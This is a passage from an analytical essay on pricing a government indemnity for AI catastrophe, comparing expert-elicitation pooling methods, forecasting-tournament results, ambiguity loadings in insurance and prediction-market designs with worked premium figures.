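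The arithmetic mean is better for setting a premium, because the pure premium is itself an average over the possibilities. The geometric mean may be the best single guess at the true probability, but if the agency is still unsure of that guess, its expected loss is above $50 million. How much to charge for the disagreement itself is a separate question. However, the highest estimate dominates the arithmetic mean. In the worked case, the 1% estimate accounts for 90% of the premium, so the agency needs some reason to believe the expert who gave it.

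Pooling also goes wrong when an analyst averages experts' percentiles instead of their whole distributions. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts think is almost impossible. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes an elicitation in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distributions was close to the true number, 200.

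### Do performance weights work?

A method that fits its weights to the seed questions will look good on those questions. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen tested whether Cooke's performance weights would also beat equal weights on questions that weren't used to set them. He left out one seed question at a time in each of 14 studies. Performance weights did better in 9 of the studies, which could easily be luck.

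Later tests have been larger. Colson and Cooke calculated weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better in at least 42 studies would be about one in five million.

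Cooke helped write both papers, so he was testing his own method, but the data are public. On unseen questions, the performance-weighted distributions won because they were much narrower than the equally weighted ones. They were somewhat less well calibrated, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54. For central estimates, most of the benefit came from asking experts for ranges. The average of the experts' medians had an error 46% larger than the median of their equally weighted distributions, and 65% larger than the median with performance weights. By that measure, switching from equal to performance weights reduces the error by only about a tenth.

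Sceptics also doubt that a handful of seed questions can tell experts apart. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Most studies use about ten questions per expert. In reply, Cooke and his colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel to see how much experts would differ if performance were only luck. Experts in the real panels differed far more than those in the shuffled ones, so some experts really are better, at least on one set of questions in one sitting.

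The answers to seed questions about AI also tend to move together. If AI progress is faster than expected, an expert will be wrong in the same direction about every benchmark. Calleo shows in simulations that when seeds share a cause, the standard score can reject up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts in a test meant to reject 5%. In three real studies from the social sciences, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Each added question helps less, and if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them holds more information than about 15 independent ones.

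Weights also can't correct an error that all the experts share. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) examined where the true answers fell within experts' ranges. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. Nearly everyone was too high on some questions and too low on others.

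### What panels have said about AI catastrophe

The largest attempt to elicit the risk of an AI catastrophe is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that studies prediction, ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. They made forecasts alone, worked on them in teams, and could win money by writing arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Hadshar, in an article written with the institute, gives the median probabilities of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

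| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Suppose the $50 billion indemnity covered only this event. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate gives an annual premium of about $14 million and the AI experts' gives about $82 million, a sixfold gap. But an annual premium covers the coming year, and the two groups disagree more about the near term. Their estimates for the eight years to 2030, spread the same way, give premiums of about $0.6 million and $22 million, a thirty-five-fold gap.

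*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts and superforecasters argued for four months, but neither side materially moved the other. Who took part may partly explain this. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, against 9% of the superforecasters. An agency that recruited volunteers could end up with the same imbalance.

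The wording of the question may matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of a percentage, and gave them examples of very unlikely events, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. A change that large would turn a $500 million premium into $500. One of the institute's staff thought experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, which is likely, but nobody had tested it. An agency should try several wordings on a separate group before it uses one to set premiums.

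By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%. For AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

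This is some reason to trust the AI experts more, but it is weaker than it looks because all four results reflect the same surprise, which makes them closer to one observation than to four. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' own answers are a better reason to raise their figure. During the tournament, those who later answered a follow-up survey put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When asked in the survey to assume that human-level AI had arrived by 2070, they put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%. Someone who reasons this way should become more worried on learning that AI is progressing faster than expected.

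The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a newer panel of more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. In May and June 2026, it asked them about the same kind of catastrophe under two assumptions about AI progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the risk by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. A price setter could use such answers to publish in advance a schedule of premiums that rise as models pass stated tests. This would be more predictable for developers than asking experts again after every release.

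A schedule would also be less exposed to the panel's large errors about timing. In April and May 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% success. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

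The same panel also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put it at 62% by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster at 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such a disaster, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Together, the experts' answers imply a risk of roughly 3% a year, or a premium of about $1.5 billion in the worked case. But 50 deaths would cost a tiny fraction of $50 billion, and most of the 62% may come from accidents of that size. An agency therefore has to ask about the exact event that triggers payment.

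### Eliciting the effect of AI on biological and cyber harm

Expert elicitation is more useful for pricing when experts estimate how much AI changes a specific risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

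If each such epidemic triggered the $50 billion payment, the extra 1.2 percentage points would cost $600 million a year, shared among all the developers whose models have the capability. The developers did not cause the 0.3% risk, so they should not pay for it.

The study also shows how a panel could put a price on safeguards. The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4%, a difference of $425 million a year, when they assumed that AI companies had protected their models against misuse and that the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Developers control only the first of those measures, so a price setter would need separate estimates before giving anyone a discount.

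Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. That error would have been harmless in a premium schedule, because the experts had estimated what the risk would be if AI had the capability. Under a fixed premium based on their unconditional forecast, developers would have paid too little for years.

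The institute's 2026 panel forecast cybercrime losses in dollars. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. These totals combine many small frauds and thefts, so they are little help in estimating the chance of one $50 billion attack. Annual losses would make excellent seed questions, though, because the FBI publishes a new figure every year.

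### Does skill carry over to rare catastrophes?

Choosing or weighting panel members by their track records assumes that people who do well on questions whose answers can be checked will also do well at estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The best direct evidence, from the persuasion tournament, is discouraging. The correlation between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk was close to zero, so weighting the panel by accuracy would hardly have changed its estimate.

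The more accurate people disagree with each other about catastrophes as much as everyone else does, though this doesn't mean that accuracy is irrelevant to judging them. A few more years of results wouldn't settle the argument either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

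Small probabilities are also hard to test. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each event on a long list, and the agency wants to check that the right answer isn't 1%. Even if none of the events happens, the agency needs about 300 independent questions to reject 1% at the usual 5% level. Ordinary tournaments contain few such questions, so a superforecaster's record mostly shows skill at telling 20% from 40%.

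Skill at one task may not carry over to another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. A price setter using an event tree needs both kinds of estimate, because links between steps can raise the premium a lot.

Defenders of performance weights have two good replies. First, equal weights also rest on an assumption, that experts don't differ in any way worth measuring, which Cooke's shuffling test contradicts. Second, the premium covers one year. The tournament compared short-run accuracy with beliefs about 2100, but an agency needs a forecast for the next twelve months, much closer to the horizon on which forecasters have been shown to be accurate.

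Breaking the question into a tree of smaller ones also helps. Nobody can show skill at predicting $50 billion disasters, but experts can be tested on resolvable questions, such as how often testers defeat a model's safeguards or how many attacks on infrastructure succeed. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to generate 75 such questions about AI risk. It therefore makes sense to weight experts by their past performance for the early steps of the tree. For the last step, how bad a successful attack would be, the agency has little to test experts on, so weighting them equally is more honest.

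### AI systems as panellists

AI forecasters could ease the shortage of seed questions, because a model can answer thousands of them in a day. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that teams of its best human forecasters had beaten teams of the best bots in all four quarterly contests up to mid-2025. As of May 2026, its best humans were still ahead of individual bots. But the bots were improving steadily, and in the spring of 2026 one finished 33rd out of 1,130 in an open tournament. If the trends continued in a straight line, bots would match superforecasters around November 2026 on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark and in June 2027 on Metaculus's own.

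Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to optimistic readings of such results and argues for combining humans with AI. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the Metaculus review also cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made human forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Anyone designing an indemnity programme now should plan for AI forecasters that match its best human ones.

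Forecasting bots would need adjusting before an agency could use them. More than a third of the winning bots in one Metaculus tournament never gave a probability outside fixed limits, since one confident mistake can erase a season's gains. In the worked case, a bot that never goes below 1% can't produce a premium under $500 million. The agency would also have to test bots only on future events, because the answers to past ones may be in a model's training data. The most awkward problem is that the best models come from the companies that would pay the premium, so an agency might end up using Claude to estimate the risk from Anthropic. Using models from several rival developers and publishing the prompts would help.

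### How a panellist could move the price

Suppose a panel has 21 members, of whom seven believe the probability is 0.01%, seven 0.1% and seven 1%. One of those who believe 0.1% wants to change the premium and so reports either 0.0001% or 10%.

| Pooling rule | All honest | One reports 0.0001% | One reports 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $185 million | $183 million | $421 million |
| Arithmetic mean without the two highest and two lowest | $169 million | $166 million | $196 million |
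| Geometric mean | $50 million | $36 million | $62 million |
| Median | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |

The arithmetic mean barely changes if a developer lies to lower the estimate of its own risk, as it would be inclined to do, but it is very sensitive to a lie that raises the estimate, which a competitor might tell. The geometric mean is less sensitive to high estimates but very sensitive to low ones. A single report of zero would make the whole premium zero, so an agency using the geometric mean would need to set a minimum.

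Trimming, which discards a few of the highest and lowest answers, removes most of the effect of the high lie, but a discarded answer may come from the one person who has noticed something the others missed. A single liar has little effect on the median, but a small group can move it. If four of the experts at 0.1% reported 0.01% instead, the median would drop to 0.01% and the premium would fall from $50 million to $5 million. The same four would lower the premium based on the trimmed mean by about $11 million. An agency that used the arithmetic mean, for its accuracy, with light trimming would be reasonably safe from both kinds of lie.

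Performance weights protect against manipulation by people who know little, since they will fail the seed questions, but they protect less well against a developer's own staff. An employee who has seen unreleased test results could do very well on seed questions about AI, earn a high weight and then understate the risk of catastrophe, an answer nobody will ever check. In some of the studies that Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi examined, the method gave all the weight to one expert, which in this case could let a single employee set the premium.

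Payments for truthful answers are meant for questions whose answers can't be checked, but Trout notes that one such method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, works only if respondents predict each other's answers from their own knowledge, so participants must not survey the experts just beforehand. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute now publishes the views of several hundred experts. The tournament's method for long-run questions, called reciprocal scoring, also paid people for predicting what others would say. Superforecasters did better at it, but Hadshar notes that this was because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members often talk to each other.

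The seismic committee's division of labour would make better use of developers' knowledge. Developers could be proponents, who present evidence to the panel, answer its questions and argue that their models are safe. Evaluators who have no stake in the premium, and who are appointed by someone the developers don't control, would make the estimates. A developer could still mislead the evaluators, but only with evidence that the agency's inspectors can check.

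## Loading the price for ambiguity when there is no loss record

Honest, well-informed evaluators could still disagree about the worked case by a factor of a hundred, with estimates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The arithmetic mean is 0.37%, which gives a pure premium of $185 million. Private insurers usually add a loading when a probability is this uncertain. Some of their reasons would apply to a government, but most would not.

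### Two kinds of ambiguity

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. The first holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, draws a ball and wins a prize if the colours match. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they have to name, and no single probability can explain this. If they chose by probability alone, avoiding the second urn when betting on red would mean they thought it held fewer than 50 red balls. They would then think it held more than 50 black ones and prefer it when betting on black. People who choose the first urn both times are averse to ambiguity itself.

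Dietz and Walker (2016), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, turn this into a definition for insurance. An insurer faces ambiguity when several probability models might be right and they give different chances of the same loss. If the models agree, the insurer faces only ordinary risk, however large the loss.

*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes imprecision from conflict. Two advisers are imprecise if they both put a probability somewhere between 0.5% and 2%, and they conflict if one puts it at 0.5% and the other at 2%. The three experts in the worked case conflict. They would be imprecise if they all gave the same range of 0.01% to 1%.

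### When the mean is enough

An insurer that cares only about its average profit can ignore ambiguity, as Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, show. If expert i has weight wᵢ and puts the probability of a loss L at pᵢ, the expected payout is

w₁p₁L + w₂p₂L + w₃p₃L = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃)L

The term in brackets is the weighted mean probability, p̄. With equal weights it is 0.37%, and the insurer charges the same price as if all three experts agreed on that figure.

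An insurer that also dislikes large losses would charge more than $185 million. But for a single all-or-nothing payment, expected utility theory (the standard economic account of choice under risk) implies that it would charge the same extra amount if the experts all agreed on the mean, because it pays either $50 billion or nothing and the mean determines the chance of each.

Ambiguity matters to such an insurer once it covers several developers. Suppose it indemnifies five, and whichever expert is right about one is right about all of them. The expected payout is $925 million a year whether or not the experts disagree. If they all put each developer's annual chance of catastrophe at 0.37%, the chance of two or more catastrophes in the same year is about 0.014%. With the three conflicting estimates it is 0.033%, because if the pessimist is right, all five developers are more dangerous than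 the 0.37% average.

### Why insurers charge more, and by what formula

Hogarth and Kunreuther give several explanations for insurers' caution. Bankruptcy is expensive, and managers who share in profits but suffer badly if the firm fails are more cautious than its shareholders would like. Insurers also face a winner's curse, because customers buy from the company with the lowest estimate of the risk, which is probably too low. Each company therefore raises its price to protect itself. Actuaries also have to justify their prices to the underwriters who decide whether to offer cover, and a cautious price is easier to defend.

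The simplest formula multiplies the pure premium by a factor:

P = (1 + a) p̄L

Here *a* reflects how ambiguous the risk seems. Actuarial texts offer no method for choosing it, and Dietz and Niehoerster (2019) find that the industry appears to rely on rules of thumb. One actuary who showed their working to Hogarth and Kunreuther multiplied the expected loss by 100/70 for an ambiguous probability of 1% and by 100/80 for one of 65%.

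Some actuaries instead add a fraction of the standard deviation of the loss. In the worked case the standard deviation is about $3 billion, so a tenth of it adds $304 million. This amount would be the same if the experts all agreed on 0.37%, so for a single indemnity it is a charge for risk and not for ambiguity.

The alpha-maxmin rule comes from decision theory. It ignores everything except the highest and lowest estimates and gives the highest a weight of α:

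P = [α p_max + (1 − α) p_min] L

| Rule | Premium in the worked case |
|---|---|
| Mean of the three estimates, no loading | $185 million |
| Mean plus a 25% loading | $231 million |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.5 | $252.5 million |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.75 | $376 million |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 1 | $500 million |

Equal weights give a probability of 0.505%. The premium is $67.5 million higher than in the first row only because the rule ignores the expert at 0.1%. The difference is not a charge for ambiguity, since equal weights represent a neutral attitude when the possible probabilities lie symmetrically around their centre. Ignoring experts between the extremes also makes the rule easy to manipulate, because a single panellist who reported 10% would raise the equal-weight premium to $2.5 billion. *Catastrophe Models and Insurance Decision Making Under Ambiguity* proposes grading sets of probabilities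 by how much confidence they deserve, and letting the insurer's cautiousness determine which set to use. An agency that did this could leave out an extreme estimate with little support.

Dietz and Walker start from the capital an insurer holds to avoid ruin. It holds the smallest amount Z for which

α × (highest estimate of the chance that losses exceed Z) + (1 − α) × (lowest estimate) ≤ θ

where θ is the chance of ruin it will tolerate. If a new contract raises the required capital from Z₀ to Z₁, and capital costs y per dollar per year, the price is

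P = p̄L + y(Z₁ − Z₀)

leaving administrative costs aside. The ambiguity loading is the part of this price that would disappear if the models agreed. In one version, the models agree on how much losses vary but not on their average, and the insurer thinks every average between A and B equally likely. The loading then simplifies to

[y / (1 + y)] × (2α − 1) × (B − A)/2

The ambiguity load is positive only if α, the weight on the worst case, is more than half. If expected losses range from $5 million to $500 million, α is 0.75 and capital costs 5%, the load is about $6 million.

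Ambiguity can raise the price far more when the catastrophe is all-or-nothing. Suppose an insurer with no other business tolerates a 0.5% chance of ruin. If the experts agreed that the chance of the catastrophe was 0.37%, the insurer could hold no capital against it and charge $185 million. With conflicting estimates and α at 0.75, the weighted chance is 0.75%, which is above the insurer's limit, so it has to hold roughly $50 billion. If that capital costs 5% a year, the price rises to about $2.7 billion. The jump would be less abrupt for a large insurer with other business, but the example helps explain why some companies refuse ambiguous catastrophe risks.

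### What insurers charge in experiments

Real policies rarely differ only in ambiguity, so most of the evidence comes from surveys in which professionals price imaginary risks. Hogarth and Kunreuther wrote to 1,165 North American actuaries, and 42% sent usable replies. In the survey's scenario, a computer maker wanted to price a one-year warranty against a fault that would cost $100 to repair. The actuaries received different versions, in which the probability of a fault was 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and was either well established or a best estimate that experts disputed. Faults were either independent or so closely linked that if one computer failed, they all would.

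When faults were independent, the expected loss averaged 85% of the quoted price if the probability was known and 56% if it was ambiguous. When all the computers would fail together, the figures were 60% and 36%. Under expected utility theory, the 60% and 36% should be equal, because the insurer faces a single all-or-nothing loss. Six actuaries refused to insure at all, five of them because the failures were linked and their probability was ambiguous.

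*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports the results closest to AI catastrophe risk. For 100,000 computers that would all fail together, the median price was ten times the expected loss when the 0.1% probability of failure was ambiguous, and equal to the expected loss when the probability was known. The same multiple would raise the $50 million premium in the worked case to $500 million.

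That figure comes from about twenty actuaries at most, and it may overstate their aversion to ambiguity. They had only a "best estimate" of the probability, which need not be the mean. When the estimate is close to zero, the true probability can be much further above it than below it, so the mean can be higher. In the worked case, someone could reasonably call 0.1% the best estimate while the mean is 0.37%. An insurer with no aversion to ambiguity would then charge 3.7 times $50 million.

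Kunreuther and colleagues also surveyed underwriters, using a $1 million loss with a probability of 1%, so the expected loss was $10,000. Some priced earthquake damage to a factory and some priced pollution from an underground chemical tank. All of them also priced an unnamed risk. The average cover they offered per dollar of premium implies these prices:

| | Unnamed risk | Earthquake | Leaking tank |
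|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and loss both known | $15,900 | $19,600 | $17,500 |
| Ambiguous probability | $24,400 | $23,300 | $27,000 |
| Uncertain size of loss | $17,900 | $23,800 | $24,400 |
| Both | $27,000 | $29,400 | $32,300 |

Ambiguity about the probability raised the price by 54% for the tank and by 19% for the earthquake. Only 43 of the 190 companies approached replied, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

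Kunreuther and colleagues warn that insurers may load the same uncertainty twice, once when an actuary recommends a price and again when an underwriter adjusts it. An agency pricing AI risk could do the same without noticing. If its modellers raised each of the four probabilities in the event tree by a quarter to be cautious, the premium would be 2.4 times too high before anyone added a loading.

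Cabantous and colleagues tested whether the kind of ambiguity matters. They asked 80 American insurance professionals to price cover for homes against a fire, flood or hurricane that would do $100,000 of damage to each. Two modelling firms either agreed that the chance of damage was 1%, agreed that it was between 0.5% and 2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. Average one-year premiums were 25% higher when the firms agreed on the range than when they agreed on 1%, and 30% higher when they disagreed.

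The experiment is weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than those percentages suggest. The 1% in the unambiguous case is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, but their arithmetic mean is 1.25%, so an insurer neutral towards ambiguity would charge 25% more than in the unambiguous case. The paper repeats its analysis with the arithmetic mean, but it uses an expected loss of $1,125 where its numbers give $1,250. Measured against $1,250, the average premium for imprecise advice is 28% above the expected loss, the same as in the unambiguous case. The median premiums still show aversion, at $1,500 for imprecise advice and $1,925 for conflicting advice, compared with $1,000 when the firms agreed on 1%.

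Conflict raised the average price only 4.5% more than imprecision did, which could easily be chance. For fires, insurers charged significantly less when the firms disagreed than when they were imprecise. *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous, 2007), an earlier survey of 78 French actuaries, found that conflict raised prices more than imprecision did. The evidence that insurers dislike ambiguity is reasonably good, but it doesn't give an agency a reliable percentage to copy or a good reason to treat a divided panel differently from a vague one.

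### Should a government charge the loading?

Several of the reasons private insurers load the price for ambiguity do not apply to a national government. A government would not fail after paying $50 billion, so it does not need to set aside capital to avoid ruin. If it is the only seller of the indemnity, it faces no winner's curse. Kunreuther and colleagues cite an estimate that American state funds for leaking tanks charged about 10% of the commercial price. Part of that gap may be a subsidy, so it does not prove that private insurers were overcharging.

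The best-known case against a loading is a theorem that Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind published in 1970. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979) quotes their conclusion that when the public bears the risk of an investment, "the government should ignore uncertainty". This is because, as more people share a risk, each person's cost of bearing it shrinks faster than their share of the loss. If 150 million taxpayers share a $50 billion payout, each loses $333. A 0.37% annual chance of that payout costs each of them $1.23 a year on average. For someone who spends $50,000 a year and has a typical dislike of risk (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), the uncertainty adds less than one cent. Across all taxpayers, that is a trivial loading of about $1.2 million on an expected annual loss of $185 million.

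*A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Foldes and Rees, 1977) sets out the theorem's conditions, one of which is that each person's share of the cost becomes negligible as the population grows. A $50 billion indemnity comes close enough to meeting this condition, but a $20 trillion catastrophe does not, because it would cost each taxpayer $133,000.

Arrow and Lind's argument also requires the government to collect all the benefits of the project and pay all its costs. They admitted that this was unrealistic, and an AI indemnity does not come close to meeting the condition, since developers keep the profits and victims bear any losses that the government doesn't cover. Taxpayers therefore have a strong claim to the full pure premium, but it does not follow that they should receive more when experts disagree.

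The losses must also be independent of people's other income, which is the condition an AI catastrophe is most likely to break. Trout and colleagues write that three companies supply the models behind over 80% of deployments. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) regard this concentration as the clearest new problem for insurers, because one faulty model could cause losses at many insurers at once. Trout and colleagues also write that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in output if it set off a slowdown. Taxpayers would then have to pay when they were poorer. If their spending had fallen by 10%, the same assumption about risk aversion would make each dollar worth about 23% more to them, which justifies a loading of $43 million. That loading would be just as appropriate if every expert agreed on 0.37%,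 because it is a charge for the timing of the losses. Calling it an ambiguity loading could lead the agency to charge it twice.

Spreading the payout also reduces the cost of ambiguity less than the cost of risk. If taxpayers judged the indemnity by the worst estimate, as alpha-maxmin with α = 1 implies, each would want $3.33 a year instead of $1.23. The extra $2.10 adds up to $315 million, and sharing the payout among more people would not reduce that total. The agency therefore has to decide whether to count taxpayers' dislike of ambiguity. It probably shouldn't count it for its own sake, since a government that priced every programme at the worst estimate would overcharge on average.

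### Charging for what a developer could disclose

Ambiguity aversion is more reasonable when the other party knows more. A player should avoid betting on an urn with an unknown mix of balls if the person offering the bet has looked inside, and developers similarly know more about their systems than the government does. The reinsurers Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed seemed to make this distinction. They would usually cover a risk that experts disagreed about, perhaps at a higher price, but they tended to refuse if they thought they were missing a fact that could matter. A government that has promised an indemnity can't refuse, but it can charge more until the developer supplies the missing fact.

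A premium based only on the mean gives developers little reason to help narrow the range of experts' estimates. Suppose a developer's security records would narrow the estimates to 0.2%, 0.37% and 0.54%. The mean would still be 0.37%, so sharing the records would not lower the developer's premium. Under alpha-maxmin with α at 0.75, the premium would fall from $376 million to $228 million.

A developer whose records support an estimate of 1% would still keep them secret, because disclosure would raise its premium from $376 million to $500 million. The agency could remove the advantage of secrecy by using the highest credible estimate whenever a developer withholds evidence. It would need a rule for what counts as credible, because a developer's rivals gain from a high estimate.

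A loading on the whole range of expert estimates would be unfair to a careful developer that has disclosed everything. Experts disagree partly about things nobody understands yet, such as how much damage a new kind of attack would do. The developer can't reduce that part of the range, and a premium based on the mean estimate already includes it, because the highest estimate accounts for most of the premium.

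The agency can use the event tree to separate the two sources of ambiguity. Suppose outsiders put the Access step (criminals get use of the model with its safeguards defeated) anywhere from 5% to 40%, and the Scale step (the losses are large enough to trigger the indemnity) between 3% and 30%, with a mean of 10%. The developer's records could narrow the first range but not the second. The agency could therefore price Access at 40% until it sees the records, and price Scale at its mean. With the other two steps unchanged, the premium starts at $100 million and falls to $12.5 million if the records support 5%. Pricing Scale at 30% as well would raise the starting premium to $300 million, and no disclosure by the developer could remove that threefold increase.

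Even complete records might leave a wide range for Access, since tests of safeguards are imperfect. The loading should therefore depend on what the developer has withheld, not on how much the experts still disagree. The agency would also have to publish a list of tests it expects developers to run, and treat any missing result as withheld. Otherwise a developer could avoid the loading by not running tests whose results it might have to disclose.

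## Prediction markets and contracts on catastrophe

Unlike panellists, traders lose money if a catastrophe proves them wrong. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract on a covered catastrophe this year costs $0.001. Someone who thinks the probability is 1% would buy it, because they value it at $0.01. Someone who thinks the probability is 0.01% would expect to profit from the opposite contract, which costs $0.999 and pays $1 if there is no catastrophe. Their trades push the price towards a figure between their beliefs, and people read the price as a probability. Here that probability is 0.1%, which gives a premium of $50 million in the worked case.

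That reading assumes that a dollar is worth the same whether or not the event happens. If traders are poorer after a catastrophe and, like the taxpayers in the earlier example, value a dollar 23% more, a contract with a true probability of 0.1% will cost about 0.123 cents, and the premium will be $61.5 million. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) calls such a price a risk-neutral probability. An agency that used it would already be charging extra because the losses come when people are poorer, so it shouldn't add that loading again.

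Rounding can cause much larger errors. Kalshi is the largest prediction market regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures exchanges. Diercks and colleagues note that its prices run from $0.01 to $0.99. With a one-cent minimum, the lowest possible premium in the worked case is $500 million, whether the true probability is 1% or 0.01%.

### A market maker that always quotes a price

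Contracts on rare events attract few traders, so a buyer may find nobody willing to sell. The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule gets round this with a program that trades with anyone at a price set by a formula. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, set out the mathematics. If traders hold *y* contracts that pay if the catastrophe happens and *n* that pay if it doesn't, the program calculates a cost function

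C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and charges each trader the amount by which the trade raises C. The current price of the first contract is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The liquidity parameter, *b*, determines how much money it takes to move the price.

Suppose *b* is $100,000 and the price starts at 0.1%. A trader who believes the probability is 1% can buy about 231,000 contracts for $905, which raises the price to 1%. The trader makes about $230,000 if the catastrophe happens and loses the $905 if it doesn't. The expected profit for a trader who is right is about $1,400, but the trade raises the premium by $450 million. A larger *b* would make the price harder for both honest traders and manipulators to move, but it would also increase the operator's possible loss. With *b* at $100 million, the same trade would cost $905,000, and the operator could lose up to $691 million if the catastrophe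 happened.

### Markets for one developer or one model

The price of a contract on any AI catastrophe reflects the risk from the whole industry. To set one developer's premium, the agency needs a contract on catastrophes caused by that developer. To set the premium for a model before its release, the agency needs a conditional contract, where the exchange returns everyone's money if the developer doesn't release the model.

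Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of releasing its next model this year, and the model, if released, has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe. An ordinary contract on a catastrophe from that model would cost 0.1 cents and a conditional one 0.2 cents. If the agency used the ordinary price to set a premium due on release, it would charge $50 million instead of $100 million.

Conditional prices reflect correlation, which can differ from causation. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the example of a health measure that governments adopt only when many people are dying. Traders would correctly predict more deaths with the measure than without it, even if it works. Developers might likewise add an expensive safeguard only to their most dangerous models. Contracts conditional on the safeguard would then make it look harmful,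 and an agency that used those prices to set discounts would penalise developers who added it.

A conditional price also becomes less reliable if it affects the decision. If a high price leads to a premium so large that the developer cancels the release, the exchange returns all the stakes, and traders who exaggerated the risk lose nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues note that such markets need a decision-maker who sometimes chooses at random, so that every option could be chosen. For AI, that would mean occasionally releasing a model that traders considered too dangerous, which no government should do.

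### Why catastrophe contracts misprice

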